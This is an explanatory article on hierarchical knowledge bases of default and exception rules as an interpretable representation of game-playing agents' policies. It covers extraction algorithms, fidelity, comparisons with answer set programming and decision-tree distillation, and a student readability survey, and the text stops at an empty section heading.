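# Hierarchical Knowledge Bases as a Readable Alternative to Neural Networks in Game-Playing Agents

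## What is a hierarchical knowledge base, and how does an agent act on one?

A hierarchical knowledge base (HKB) is a set of if-then rules ordered in levels from general to specific, in which specific rules override general ones. A very small HKB for an arcade game might have three rules: usually move right; if there is a hole ahead, jump; if there is a hole ahead and an enemy on the far side, wait. Researchers mostly use HKBs to write down what a game-playing program has learned, in a form that people can read from the top down. In some experiments, the program then uses the written rules to play.

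Agents more often store such knowledge in a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights that training gradually adjusts until the network's outputs serve the task. DeepMind used this approach for a program that learned to play several Atari video games without prior knowledge of them. Its Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol, combines neural networks with a search procedure. A neural network can support excellent play, but a person who inspects its stored knowledge finds only numbers. Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner (2016), two computer scientists at TU Dortmund University, proposed a layered rule base as a readable counterpart in *When Should Learning Agents Switch to Explicit Knowledge?*. Apeldoorn (2023) developed the idea at thesis length in *Comprehensible Knowledge Base Extraction for Learning Agents*, under the full name "exception-tolerant hierarchical knowledge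 base".

### Agents, and what they can learn

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. In Apeldoorn's model, it has a fixed number of sensors, n, each with a finite list of possible values. A robot in a grid world, the chessboard-like test environment used in this literature, may have two sensors, one for its column (x0, x1, x2 and so on) and one for its row (y0, y1, y2 and so on). The state is the set of sensor values at one moment, for instance x0 ∧ y5, where ∧ means "and". A complete state includes a value for every sensor, while a partial state includes values for only some of them. For example, the partial state x0 covers the whole left-hand column of the grid.

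The state is "complete" only relative to the sensors. If no sensor registers a monster behind a wall, the monster is not part of the state, and no rule can use it. The finite lists of values are less restrictive in games than they would be elsewhere, because things like board cells and inventories are already discrete. Using a continuous reading, such as a temperature, requires dividing it into ranges first.

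In each state the agent picks one action from a finite set, and the environment moves to a successor state. A learning agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how good the latest result is. In the test grids of Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner, the agent lost one point for an ordinary step, a hundred for a step into water, and none for reaching the goal, so it did best by reaching the goal quickly without entering water. Each reward reflects only the immediate result of a step. The agent loses one point whether it steps away from the water or away from the goal, and it has to learn over many attempts which step was a mistake.

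Such an agent may store two kinds of knowledge. A policy maps states to the actions the agent takes. A forward model predicts what happens when the agent takes a given action in a given state. Someone who has just learned how the chess pieces move has a forward model of chess but hardly any policy. A beginner who instead memorised ten opening moves, without knowing why they are legal, would have a small part of a policy but no forward model.

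The standard trial-and-error method for finding a policy is Q-learning, which learns a number for the worth of each action in each state. After every action the agent moves the old number a little way towards the reward it has just received plus the best number so far for the state it has reached:

q′(s, a) = (1 − α) · q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max q(s′, a′))

Here s is the old state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the successor state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the number, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner's values (α = 0.1, γ = 0.9) and all numbers starting at zero, a first step onto open ground changes its entry to −0.1, and a first step into the water changes its entry to −10. With a small probability, one in ten in their experiments, the agent ignores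 the numbers and acts at random, because it would otherwise stop discovering anything.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the other kind of knowledge, a forward model. The agent chooses a move by simulating many continuations in the model and averaging their results, and it runs more simulations of moves that have done well so far. An agent without a forward model cannot use MCTS, which is the practical reason for distinguishing the two kinds of knowledge. The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), in which agents play arcade games they have not seen before, has a planning track that provides a forward model and a learning track that does not.

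An HKB can hold either a policy or a forward model. In a policy, the "if" part of a rule describes a state and the "then" part names an action. In a forward model, the "if" part describes a state and an action, and the "then" part gives part of the result, such as a change in the score. The examples below are all policies, which are easier to picture.

### A table, a network or a list of rules

The simplest grid in Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner's paper is eight cells wide and six high, with the goal due east of the start and nothing in the way. Classic Q-learning keeps a table with one weight for every action in every state, which here makes 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 weights. A single rule, "go east", could express the policy that those weights encode.

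Still, a reader can look up any weight in a table by its state and action. To find out what the agent will do in the third cell of the second row, the reader can compare the four weights for that cell and see which is highest. But the table quickly becomes large because its size grows with the product of the number of values each sensor can take. Adding a third sensor with ten values increases the number of weights from 192 to 1,920, and the entries for states the agent never visited contain nothing useful.

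A neural network deals with both problems by approximating the table with a function that takes a state and an action and returns an estimate of the weight. The network can need far fewer weights than the table and still return a sensible estimate for states that resemble familiar ones. However, the knowledge about the third cell of the second row is stored in the same weights as the knowledge about every other cell, and Apeldoorn points out that this makes it inaccessible to people even when the problem is tiny.

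Writing an agent's knowledge as rules does not by itself make it readable, even though each rule is a sentence. Apeldoorn took an agent that had learned to walk around a stretch of water and turned each of its weighted state-action pairs into a rule. The result was a long, flat list. It was complete and correct, but a reader would struggle to see from it that the route goes up, across and down. The thesis calls this "another black box". A readable knowledge base therefore needs fewer rules, arranged so that the reader knows where to begin.

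### The definition

A rule in an HKB has the form *premise → conclusion [w]*, where the premise is a complete or partial state, the conclusion is an action and w is a weight. For an agent with n sensors, the HKB has n + 1 levels, R1 to Rn+1, some of which may be empty. The premise of every rule on level Rj contains exactly j − 1 sensor values.

Premises on level R1 have length zero. A rule there has the form ⊤ → action, where ⊤ means "always true", so it applies in every state. It is the simplest case of a default rule, a general rule that holds unless a more specific rule applies. One level down, premises contain one sensor value, on the level below that two, and so on until the lowest level, where every premise is a complete state. The thesis calls the rules on the lowest level complete rules and all the others generalized rules.

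When an algorithm learns an HKB from records of play, each rule's weight is the conditional relative frequency P(conclusion | premise). This is the share of recorded cases matching the premise where the agent took the action in the rule's conclusion. Someone who writes an HKB by hand can set the weights differently.

An exception is a rule with a different conclusion from the rule above it and a more specific premise, which contains all of the upper rule's sensor values and at least one more. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, down to the level where the premise includes a value for every sensor. Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner also define a *needed* exception. If a rule leads to the wrong action in some state, an exception that corrects it is needed only if no other rule on the same level as the wrong rule matches the state, has the right conclusion and has a higher weight than the wrong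 rule.

Apeldoorn (2024), in *Comprehensible Extraction of Knowledge Bases for Learning Agents in Games*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent starts in the lower left corner of a grid, x0 ∧ y0, and has learned to reach the lower right corner, x7 ∧ y0, by going around an obstacle. The record of its walk contains 17 state-action pairs: Up five times in the left-hand column (x0 ∧ y0 to x0 ∧ y4), Right seven times along the top row (x0 ∧ y5 to x6 ∧ y5) and Down five times in the right-hand column (x7 ∧ y5 to x7 ∧ y1). The learned knowledge base has four rules.

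| Level | Rule | Share of matching cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | ⊤ → Right | 7 of 17 | 0.41 |
| R2 | x0 → Up | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| R2 | x7 → Down | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| R3 | x0 ∧ y5 → Right | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |

Read from the top, the rules are to go right by default, up in the leftmost column, down in the rightmost column, and right in the top left corner. The corner rule is a second-order exception because it corrects the rule for the leftmost column, which itself corrects the default.

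### From a state to an action

A person reads the base from the top. The agent searches it from the bottom, with a procedure that Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner introduced and later papers kept:

1. Take the current sensor values and go to the most specific level.
2. Look for rules on that level whose whole premise occurs among the sensor values.
3. If there are any, return the conclusion of the one with the highest weight and stop. If several share the highest weight, return all their conclusions, and let the agent pick one at random.
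4. If there are none, move up one level and return to step 2. R1 comes last.

(Anyone who programs this from the 2016 paper should know that the loop printed there ends before it reaches R1. The paper's own worked example does fall back to R1, which is clearly the intention.)

In the top left corner, x0 ∧ y5, the search begins on R3, where the premise of the only rule matches, and the answer is Right. The rule "x0 → Up" also matches this state, but the search stops before reaching it. In a cell halfway along the top row, x4 ∧ y5, the rule on R3 fails because it requires x0. Both rules on R2 fail too, since one requires x0 and the other x7. The search then reaches R1, whose empty premise matches any state, and the answer is again Right. The agent makes the same move in both cells for different reasons. An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell these reasons apart, but Apeldoorn notes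 that the reasoning procedure can return the rule it used along with the action.

At worst, the search checks every rule once, and Apeldoorn argues that it will usually check far fewer. If the search often has to climb to the top, exceptions are rare in that environment and the base will be small. If exceptions are common, the base will be large, but the search will tend to stop at a low level. This argument is about typical cases and is not a guarantee. Speed matters because the learning track of GVGAI at one time allowed an agent 40 milliseconds per decision.

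A rule's weight describes how well the rule would do if it stood alone, so a rule with a low weight can still be reliable in the states where the agent uses it. The default rule, "usually go right", has a weight of only 0.41 because that figure counts all 17 recorded states, including the ten in which an exception takes over and the corner, which has its own rule. In the six recorded states where the default decides the move, it is right every time. The rule for the left-hand column is also right in all five states that the corner rule leaves to it. The procedure compares weights only within a level, so a rule's weight has no effect on rules at other levels.

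Because rules within a level are compared by weight, two HKBs with the same behaviour and the same number of rules can differ in how clear they are. Someone could delete the corner rule and add "y5 → Right" to R2 instead. The agent went right in seven of the eight recorded states in the top row, so the new rule would have weight 0.875. In the top left corner, Right would beat Up, which has weight 0.83. In the top right corner, Down, with weight 1.0, would beat Right. The altered base would make the same decision as the original in every cell, so the corner rule would no longer be a needed exception. It would also have four rules, with one level fewer. Yet the original is easier to follow, because a reader can ignore its weights, whereas a reader of the altered base needs them to tell which rule wins in the corners.

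The levels also let a reader stop at the degree of detail they want and skip the rare cases, which Apeldoorn counts among the strengths of HKBs. This seems right for getting the gist of a policy, but it is riskier for judging what the agent will achieve, because a rare case can determine whether the agent succeeds. Without its third level, the obstacle base still matches the agent's decision in 16 of the 17 recorded states. Its fidelity, meaning how often an extracted description gives the same decision as the agent it describes, is therefore 94 per cent. But an agent that followed this shortened version would reach the top left corner, try to go up, hit the edge of the grid and stay there.

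### What an HKB can always do

For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, Apeldoorn proves that some HKB reproduces every recorded decision, has no more rules than the record has state-action pairs, and also gives an answer for states outside the record. The proof starts with one complete rule for each recorded pair on the lowest level and no rules on the other levels, which reproduces the record exactly. Any one of these rules is then stripped of its premise and moved to R1. Its state still gets the right answer, because no other rule matches there and the search climbs to R1. States outside the record now get the same answer, though it may not be the action the policy would take. Any remaining rules on the lowest level with the same conclusion as the one on R1 can be removed.

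The theorem does not guarantee a readable base. An HKB with one rule per state and a single arbitrary default satisfies it, but is no more readable than the flat list the hierarchy was meant to replace. How short a base is depends on how regular the policy is and on the algorithm used to find the regularities. If the record contains different actions for the same state, the construction first keeps only the most frequent one, so the base describes the agent's most common action in each state.

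The action an HKB gives for an unrecorded state is not necessarily a good one. On an eight-by-six grid, the obstacle base gives an action for all 48 cells, though the agent acted in only 17 of them. If the agent is placed in the middle, at x4 ∧ y2, the default rule sends it right, regardless of what is there. Neither the rule nor its weight distinguishes this guess from the well-tested decisions along the top row. A neural network also extrapolates, but in an HKB one can see which rule produced the action.

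### Defaults and exceptions before HKBs

HKBs address an old problem in knowledge representation, the field that studies how to write knowledge down so that a program can draw conclusions from it. Rules that are each sensible can conflict when combined. Apeldoorn illustrates this with a robot that can only drive on smooth surfaces. Its designer writes three rules: on a smooth surface, move; on ice, stop; ice is a smooth surface. Under these rules, a robot that reaches ice must both move and stop.

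*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) addresses such cases. A default has a premise, a justification and a conclusion. The justification is an assumption that must be consistent with everything known so far. The robot's first rule could become "if the surface is smooth, and nothing rules out that it is free of ice, move." Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because new information can overturn earlier conclusions, which never happens in classical logic. The obstacle base behaves in the same way. The procedure returns Up when given only x0, but returns Right when given both x0 and y5.

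Two defaults can conflict. If the robot's designer writes "smooth, so move" and "ice, so stop" as bare defaults, without making ice an exception to the first, Reiter's logic accepts either outcome because it has no built-in preference for the more specific rule. An HKB is built around that preference. A rule's level is the length of its premise, and rules with longer premises are applied first. An HKB also avoids some conflicts because it maps a state to an action in a single step and cannot reason from "ice" to "smooth surface" to "move". The designer would therefore give the robot one sensor for the surface and two rules, "usually move" and "on ice, stop".

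The other ancestor is answer set programming (ASP), an established rule language in which "not" means "not known to be true". Nebel, Wölfl and Lindner (2016), in *Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a set of university lecture notes, describe it as a simpler variant of default logic. The route around the obstacle takes four rules in ASP as well, with ":-" for "if":

```
right :- x0, y5.
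up    :- x0, not y5.
down  :- x7.
right :- not x0, not x7.
```

The order of the lines in the ASP program has no meaning, so nothing marks the last rule as the general one. No rule overrides another, so the general rule has to list the columns where it does not hold. Apeldoorn considers this the main obstacle to reading such programs. It also makes them harder to maintain. Adding an exception for the single cell x4 ∧ y5 takes one more line in an HKB. In the ASP program, it takes a new rule and either a change to the old general rule or an extra symbol for "exceptional case" that every general rule must then check. ASP can express a great deal that an HKB cannot, and whether readers do better with the HKB has to be settled by experiment.

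### Other things that go by the name "hierarchical"

The hierarchy in an HKB is ordered by generality. In research on game-playing agents, "hierarchy" has at least two other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one.

*Perceptually Grounded Self-Diagnosis and Self-Repair of Domain Knowledge* (Jones and Goel, 2011) uses a hierarchy to break a judgement into sub-judgements. Its agent plays FreeCiv, a strategy game in which players found cities that yield resources on later turns. To decide whether a spot suits a new city, the agent estimates how much a city there would produce. That estimate depends on others, such as how the city's population will grow and how much food the surrounding terrain provides. At the bottom of the hierarchy are facts the agent can observe before it builds. Each node contains a small learned classifier that computes the node's value from the values beneath it.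 Some time after founding the city, the agent can compare the intermediate estimates with what happened and find out which was wrong. Such a hierarchy may be readable, but its lower levels supply evidence to the upper ones and never override them.

In the other usage, the levels are tasks. Wender and Watson's *Combining Case-Based Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Unit Selection* divides a real-time strategy game into a hierarchy of sub-problems and organises its agent in three connected layers. The modules in these layers combine reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, with case-based reasoning, which reuses solutions from similar past situations. Designs of this type build large skills out of smaller ones. For example, winning a skirmish involves choosing a unit, and using the unit involves moving it. The levels of an HKB do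 not build on one another in this way, because every rule, general or specific, ends in an action of the same size.

The three differ in what happens when the lowest level is removed. An HKB becomes a coarser policy, perhaps a bad one, but it still returns an action for every state that its defaults covered. The city estimate loses its inputs, and the agent built from skills can no longer move its units.

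Decision trees are closer to HKBs than either of these, since they also lead from general to specific and end in an action. Apeldoorn distinguishes the two by what their branches represent. A decision tree splits on the most informative *sensor*, so a tree for the obstacle route would split first on the column and need an outcome for all eight. The HKB singles out individual sensor *values*, x0 and x7, and leaves the six columns between them to the default.

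### Tests of inspectability

"Readable" is a vague word for comparing stores this different. Three questions about what a person can do with a store make it more exact. Can a person trace a decision to the part of the store that produced it? Can someone who has studied the store predict a decision before the agent makes it? Can a person change one belief and know beforehand which decisions will change?

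A system can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another. Decisions in the table of 192 weights are easy to trace, because the four numbers for a cell fully explain what the agent does there. A reader can predict the action in any one cell by looking it up, but this doesn't show the agent's route. While the agent is not learning, changing a number affects only that cell. Once learning resumes, the maximum in the Q-learning formula spreads the change to the weights of neighbouring cells, and from there to others. In a neural network, a person can follow the arithmetic of a decision step by step but can't interpret the steps without special tools, and changing a single weight can shift the output in many states.

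An HKB does best on tracing, because the procedure ends at one rule, or a few tied ones, and can print them. Prediction is harder than reading the rules from the top down suggests. To confirm that a default applies, a reader must check that no rule further down matches the state, which is easy with four rules but laborious with four hundred. If several rules on a level match, the reader must also compare their weights.

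The effects of changing a belief in an HKB can be large, but they are always knowable, because they reach exactly those states in which the altered rule determines the action. On the eight-by-six grid, a new conclusion for "usually go right" changes the decision in 36 of the 48 cells, only six of which lie on the route the agent learned. A new conclusion for the right-hand column changes the decision in six cells. A new complete rule for a single cell changes the decision only in that cell, which is why Apeldoorn states that only revision on the lowest level is free of side effects.

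## How is a knowledge base extracted from an agent that has learned by trial and error?

A person can write a four-rule base by hand, but when an agent has learned its own policy, an algorithm has to find the rules in the agent's weights or in a record of its play. Two main algorithms do this for HKBs. The older one, published by Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner in 2016, generates every candidate rule and then deletes most of them. The newer one, published by Apeldoorn, Hadidi and Panholzer in 2021, starts from an empty base and adds exceptions until the base reproduces the record.

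### Generating rules and deleting them

Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner modelled their algorithm on how a person explains a learned task to someone else, leaving out irrelevant details and preferring a general rule to a specific one when both work equally well. The algorithm takes as input a table with a weight for every action in every state. The table can come from Q-learning or any other method that produces such weights.

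An agent in a simple dungeon game might have two sensors and two actions. One sensor detects whether the door ahead is open or shut, and the other detects whether the agent has a key. "Go" takes the agent through an open door, or through a shut one if it has the key, and "Search" makes it look for objects in the room. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| State | Go | Search | Go, normalised | Search, normalised |
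|---|---|---|---|---|
| open ∧ key | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| open ∧ no key | 10 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| shut ∧ key | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| shut ∧ no key | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The algorithm begins by normalising the weights. It divides each one by the largest weight for the same state, so that the best action in every state gets 1. Otherwise states with large weights would dominate the averages that follow. (The formula printed in 2016 works for positive weights like these, but not for the negative weights that arise in the paper's own grids. If the weights are −1 and −4, dividing both by −1 gives 1 and 4, and the worse action comes out ahead. Apeldoorn prints a corrected formula in the thesis.)

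Next, it forms general rules by averaging over the sensors that a premise leaves out. For the premise "shut", it ignores the key and averages over the two states with a shut door, so Search gets (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.9 and Go gets (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. For the empty premise ⊤, it averages over all four states.

| Premise | Go | Search |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| open | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| shut | 0.6 | 0.9 |
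| key | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| no key | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With the eight complete rules from the first table, this makes 18 rules, two for each premise. The third step deletes the weaker rule of each pair and leaves nine: the default "Go" on R1, four rules on R2, and one complete rule for each state on R3.

In the fourth step, the algorithm deletes a rule if a more general rule, whose premise is part of the specific rule's premise, has at least the same weight. It does this even if the two rules have different conclusions. For example, it deletes "No key → Search" (0.7) because the default "Go" has a weight of 0.8. On R3, it deletes both complete rules for an open door because of "open → Go", and "shut ∧ key → Go" because of "key → Go", which leaves five rules.

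The fifth step deletes rules that repeat the conclusion of a more general rule, unless they are needed as exceptions to a rule one level up. "Open → Go" and "key → Go" repeat the default, and "shut ∧ no key → Search" repeats "shut → Search", so the algorithm deletes all three. An optional sixth step filters out rules that make no difference to the agent's decisions, but it changes nothing here. The finished base has two rules: usually go, and search if the door is shut.

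This base is short and easy to read, but it is wrong in one of the four states. When the door is shut and the agent has the key, the weights favour Go by 5 to 4, but the base returns Search. The algorithm deleted the complete rule for this state because "key → Go" covered it, then deleted "key → Go" because the default covered that. "Shut → Search" remained, so the base uses it in this state. The underlying weakness, as Apeldoorn notes in the thesis, is that the deletion steps are not directly connected to the reasoning procedure, so it is unclear whether the finished base always reflects the weights well.

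The error in the dungeon comes from the weights of second-best actions. In practice, Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner used only the state-action pairs from the best run the agent had found, partly to save computation. Suppose the best run passes through all four dungeon states, and the action taken in each gets a weight of 1 and the other action a weight of 0. The same steps then produce the default "Go" and one exception, "shut ∧ no key → Search", which together give the correct action in every state.

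The older algorithm has two further drawbacks. The number of candidate rules grows steeply with the number of sensors, and a user who stops the algorithm early gets a base still full of rules that it would have deleted. A variant in the thesis uses Apriori, an established algorithm for finding frequent combinations in data, to reduce the number of candidate rules. It starts with short premises and lengthens only those that occur often enough in the record. Raising this frequency threshold makes the variant faster but may cause it to miss rare exceptions.

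### Building the base from the top down

The newer algorithm is part of InteKRator, an open-source toolbox for learning, using and revising HKBs. It takes a record of states and actions, reduced to the most frequent action in each state, and works as follows:

1. Put the most frequent action on R1 as the default.
2. Find the recorded states for which the base returns the wrong action. If there are none, stop.
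3. For these states, create every possible rule on the next level down.
4. Keep only the new rules that the reasoning procedure needs to get these states right.
5. Delete any rules on higher levels that no longer decide a recorded state correctly, and return to step 2.

To choose among new rules, the algorithm ranks them by how often their premise and action occur together in the whole record, which keeps common cases near the top of the base. It then replaces these frequencies with the usual weights, P(conclusion | premise).

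In the dungeon, Go is the best action in three of the four states, so it becomes the default. The default is wrong only when the door is shut and the agent has no key. On R2, "no key → Search" and "shut → Search" would both correct this and have the same weight, so the algorithm picks the one whose premise comes first in the alphabet, "no key". With this rule, however, the base wrongly returns Search when the door is open and the agent has no key. On the next pass, the algorithm corrects this by adding "open ∧ no key → Go" to R3. Under the finished base, the agent goes by default, searches if it has no key, but goes if it has no key and the door is open.

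This base is correct in all four states, but it has three rules when two would be enough. Apeldoorn observes the same effect in a toy horse race with six recorded moves, where the older algorithm finds three rules and the newer one finds four. An algorithm that works downwards can't adapt its general rules to exceptions it hasn't found yet. However, a user can stop it after any level and still have a rough but usable base.

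The thesis proves that the algorithm is complete, meaning that the finished base returns the recorded action for every recorded state. The algorithm stops only when the base does this, so the proof has to show that it always stops. This is not obvious, because a new level can introduce as many errors as it corrects, as R2 did in the dungeon. But the lowest level contains only complete rules, each of which matches a single state and so can correct it without affecting any other.

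Like the earlier theorem, this guarantee covers only the recorded states and does not ensure that the knowledge base is short. The guarantee does not hold if the user stops the algorithm early.

For numeric sensors, the thesis adds k-means clustering, which sorts numbers into groups around central values, and treats each group as one sensor value. Apeldoorn tried this on a simulated road-following robot steered by a fuzzy controller, which works with graded categories such as "left" and "far left". From the recorded positions and steering movements, the algorithm learned five rules: usually steer straight; when right, steer left; when far right, steer hard left; and the mirror images of the last two. These rules match the controller's own categories well. However, when values are grouped, the completeness guarantee applies to the groups and not to the original readings.

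### When should the agent start using its own rules?

Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner wanted to know whether an agent could benefit from its extracted rules while it was still learning. They used the open grid described earlier, where the best path is seven steps due east, and a second grid of the same size in which water blocks the direct route. The best path around the water takes nine steps. The knowledge base extracted for this grid has three rules: usually go east, with one exception each for going north and south.

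To say how far learning had progressed, the experimenters first had to decide when it was finished. An agent that takes random actions may follow the best path once by luck. They therefore called a policy stable when the agent had followed the best path in k consecutive runs, with k large enough to satisfy

(1 − (1 − εφ)^l)^k ≤ 0.01

Here ε = 0.1 is the probability of a random action, φ = 0.75 is the probability that a random action is not the best one, and l is the number of steps in the best path. The inner power is the probability that a run contains no random mistake, about 0.58 for seven steps. The left side is the probability that all k runs contain at least one. The formula requires six consecutive runs in the open grid and seven in the grid with water. Averaged over 200 repetitions, the agent reached this point after about 196 runs in the open grid and 219 in the grid with water.

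The experimenters then varied when the agent extracted a base and began following it instead of the table. The average reward was highest when the agent switched after about 15 per cent of the learning process, or roughly 30 runs. When it switched earlier, the results fluctuated because the agent had seen too little and its rules were often too general or wrong. The fluctuations were larger in the grid with water, where a wrong rule can lose many points. An agent with wrong rules could even get stuck and lose points forever, so the experimenters capped the loss. When the agent switched late, it gained less because the table was already good.

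The default rule helps the agent by giving it an action in cells where the table has nothing useful yet. Generalising this way works very well in the two grids because "go east" is the right action almost everywhere on the best path. Apeldoorn argues that such regularity is common in environments that people design, such as streets and games. That may be true, but an early default would be much less likely to help in a grid with a turn in every second cell.

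The 15 per cent figure is also of little use to an agent in a new environment. It is a share of the 196 or 219 runs, and the experimenters knew those totals only because they had already let the agent finish learning many times.

### An agent that decides for itself

A later agent by the same two researchers decides when to use its rules. Before each run, it extracts a knowledge base and uses it to calculate how complicated the environment seems, relative to the most complicated environment its sensors could represent. If the result is below a threshold, the agent follows the rules during that run; otherwise, it follows the table. Q-learning continues to update the table in either case.

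Apeldoorn reports tests in four increasingly complex grids, where the agents had a limited number of runs to find the best path. In the simplest grid, the combined agent succeeded in more than two-thirds of the repetitions, while plain Q-learning rarely did. The advantage shrank as the grids grew more complex, and in the fourth grid neither agent succeeded. The estimated complexity there seldom fell below the threshold, so the combined agent hardly used its rules. A third agent, which always followed its rules, did better than plain Q-learning but worse than the combined agent, apparently because wrong early rules kept it from exploring properly.

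The researchers also tried the combined agent on Camel Race, a GVGAI game in which the player must reach the right-hand side of the screen before the other camels. The other camels' movements keep producing states the agent has not seen, so the table fills slowly. According to *Learning in GVGAI*, a book chapter on the competition's learning track, the combined agent won more than half of its games, while plain Q-learning won none under the same limit. The agent that always followed its rules did better still. Apeldoorn attributes this to the goal covering a whole side of the screen, so that even a poor knowledge base will lead the agent there. The experiment therefore shows that a crude rule can beat an almost empty table, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm extracts good rules.

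The combined agent can also start with rules written by a person. It acts on them and learns from the rewards as usual, rather than copying the rules into the table. The weights come to reflect good rules, while the poor rewards from bad rules gradually steer the agent away from the states those rules lead it to.

### Does the base describe the agent?

The agent gained from switching to the extracted rules because they differed from the table in some cells, including ones where the table held little or no information. So the knowledge base that helped the agent most after 30 runs did not accurately describe its table at that point.

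The 2016 algorithm adds to the problem by taking its data from the agent's best run, which covers only seven of the 48 cells in the open grid and nine in the grid with water. Nobody has compared the rules with the agent's choices in the other cells. Even in the cells it does cover, the best run shows only what the agent did in one successful attempt, possibly with the help of a lucky random step. The agent's current weights might favour a different action.

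Fidelity puts a number on such differences. For a set of states D, it is

fidelity = (number of states in D where base and agent choose the same action) / (number of states in D)

The result depends heavily on D. The top-down algorithm guarantees a fidelity of 100 per cent for the states in its record. In the dungeon, the faulty two-rule base has a fidelity of 75 per cent over all four states. If the agent only ever finds keys after it has passed the last shut door, the problem state never occurs, and the fidelity over the states it meets is 100 per cent. InteKRator has a function that Apeldoorn calls "checking", which reports the percentage of rows in a data set for which a base gives the recorded outcome. If the rows come from the agent's play, this percentage measures fidelity. Checking a base against the same rows from which the algorithm learned it reveals little, so a fair test needs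 fresh runs, preferably from different starting points.

How much fidelity matters depends on what the base is for. A base that describes an agent should reproduce its mistakes, since a reader may be looking for exactly these, but one that replaces the agent's table can leave them out and only has to play well. Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner make the stronger claim, that the base "can replace" a table which in practice might contain thousands of weights. After a replacement, readers no longer need to worry about fidelity, because the rules they read determine the agent's actions. But the agent also loses the table that Q-learning updates. The combined agent avoids this by keeping both, though readers then have to know which of the two determined its actions during a particular run.

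### Extracting trees and programs from neural policies

Both HKB algorithms can also work with a neural network, provided that the states consist of discrete sensor values. The older one needs the network's weights for each action, and the newer one needs only a record of its play. Researchers who extract readable policies from neural networks have often used decision trees instead. An influential example is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). As *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to several agents, describes it, VIPER trains a series of trees:

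1. Play the game with the latest tree and record the states that come up. In the first round, the network plays.
2. For each of these states, look up the action that the network would choose.
3. Add the results to the data from earlier rounds, draw a weighted sample and train a new tree on it.
4. After the last round, keep the tree that does best in testing.

The weights in the third step direct the tree's attention to states where a mistake is expensive. The weight of a state s is

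V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the state if the network plays on, and the minimum is the value of the worst available action. With the invented dungeon weights, and taking the best action's weight as V, the state "open ∧ key" gets 10 − 2 = 8 and "shut ∧ key" gets 5 − 4 = 1. If both are equally common in the data, the first is eight times as likely to enter the sample. Plain fidelity would count an error in either state the same.

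The first step addresses the untested states that cause problems for the 2016 HKB algorithm. If a tree got stuck in the top left corner, as the shortened obstacle base did, it would spend the next round there and add many examples of the correct action for that corner to the data. The top-down HKB algorithm could do the same by letting the extracted base play, recording the agent's own choice in every new state, and learning the base again from the larger record.

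*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of DAGGER, the earlier method on which VIPER builds, but not the best possible for their size. If no tree of reasonable size can approximate the network well, the extracted tree plays badly, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out. A tree that plays well may also be too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always trace the conditions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but they can't simulate a deep tree to work out the action for themselves. A large HKB would have the same weakness, although its defaults at least offer a summary.

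More recent work has tried to measure how readable an extracted policy is. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler and colleagues turn neural policies into more compact programs. Because studies with human readers are expensive, they instead measure how long a program takes to choose an action and how much memory it occupies. They found that these measurements mean little unless all the policies are first translated into a common language. Such measurements would distinguish a four-rule HKB from a flat list of hundreds of rules, but probably not the obstacle base from its altered version with "y5 → Right", which has as many rules but is harder to read.

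*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) converts a neural policy into a tree, using a method Kohler and colleagues published in 2024, and then prunes the tree step by step so that a reader can follow how it becomes simpler. The 2016 HKB algorithm also starts with too many rules and deletes most of them. In the dungeon, two deletions that each looked harmless left the base with a wrong decision. A pruned tree could go wrong in the same way, so its fidelity or game score is worth measuring again after every cut.

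## Do people understand rule hierarchies better than other representations?

A program can count the rules in a knowledge base and measure its fidelity, but testing whether the base is easy to understand requires human readers. The evidence Apeldoorn cites for the readability of HKBs is a student survey. In *Comparing Answer Set Programming and Hierarchical Knowledge Bases*, Krüger, Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner (2017) asked students to work with an HKB and an ASP program and to say which format they found clearer.

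### The student survey

The 57 participants were attending a computer science lecture course on knowledge representation at TU Dortmund University. The course had not yet covered ASP. They first read a short introduction to ASP programs and HKBs, with a small worked example of each. They then received two tasks of the same size and complexity in which a robot had to navigate across a grid. One task presented the robot's knowledge as an ASP program and the other as an HKB. For each format, the students answered four questions about what the robot would do, either in general or with particular sensor values.

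To avoid bias, the researchers used two versions of the questionnaire that introduced the formats in opposite orders, so that neither format would benefit from always coming first. They also excluded nine students who already knew one of the formats but not the other, which left 48.

About 70 per cent of these students found the HKB easier to understand, fewer than 10 per cent preferred ASP, and about 20 per cent could not decide. The students also made fewer mistakes with HKBs, but the difference was small because they made few mistakes with either format. The 48 students gave 192 answers per format, four each, so a difference of one percentage point is about two answers. Krüger and colleagues suggest that the tasks may have been too easy to show a clear difference between the formats.

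In an earlier survey by Krüger, students made slightly more mistakes with HKBs. That survey used a previous version of the questionnaire and a smaller group of students from more varied fields. Students in both surveys had similar preferences, favoring HKBs, but only the later survey found an advantage in accuracy, and it was small. Apeldoorn's 2024 summary of the thesis says that HKBs were easier to read and comprehend than ASP in the study. This fairly describes the students' opinions, but their accuracy gives it little support.

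### What the students liked and disliked

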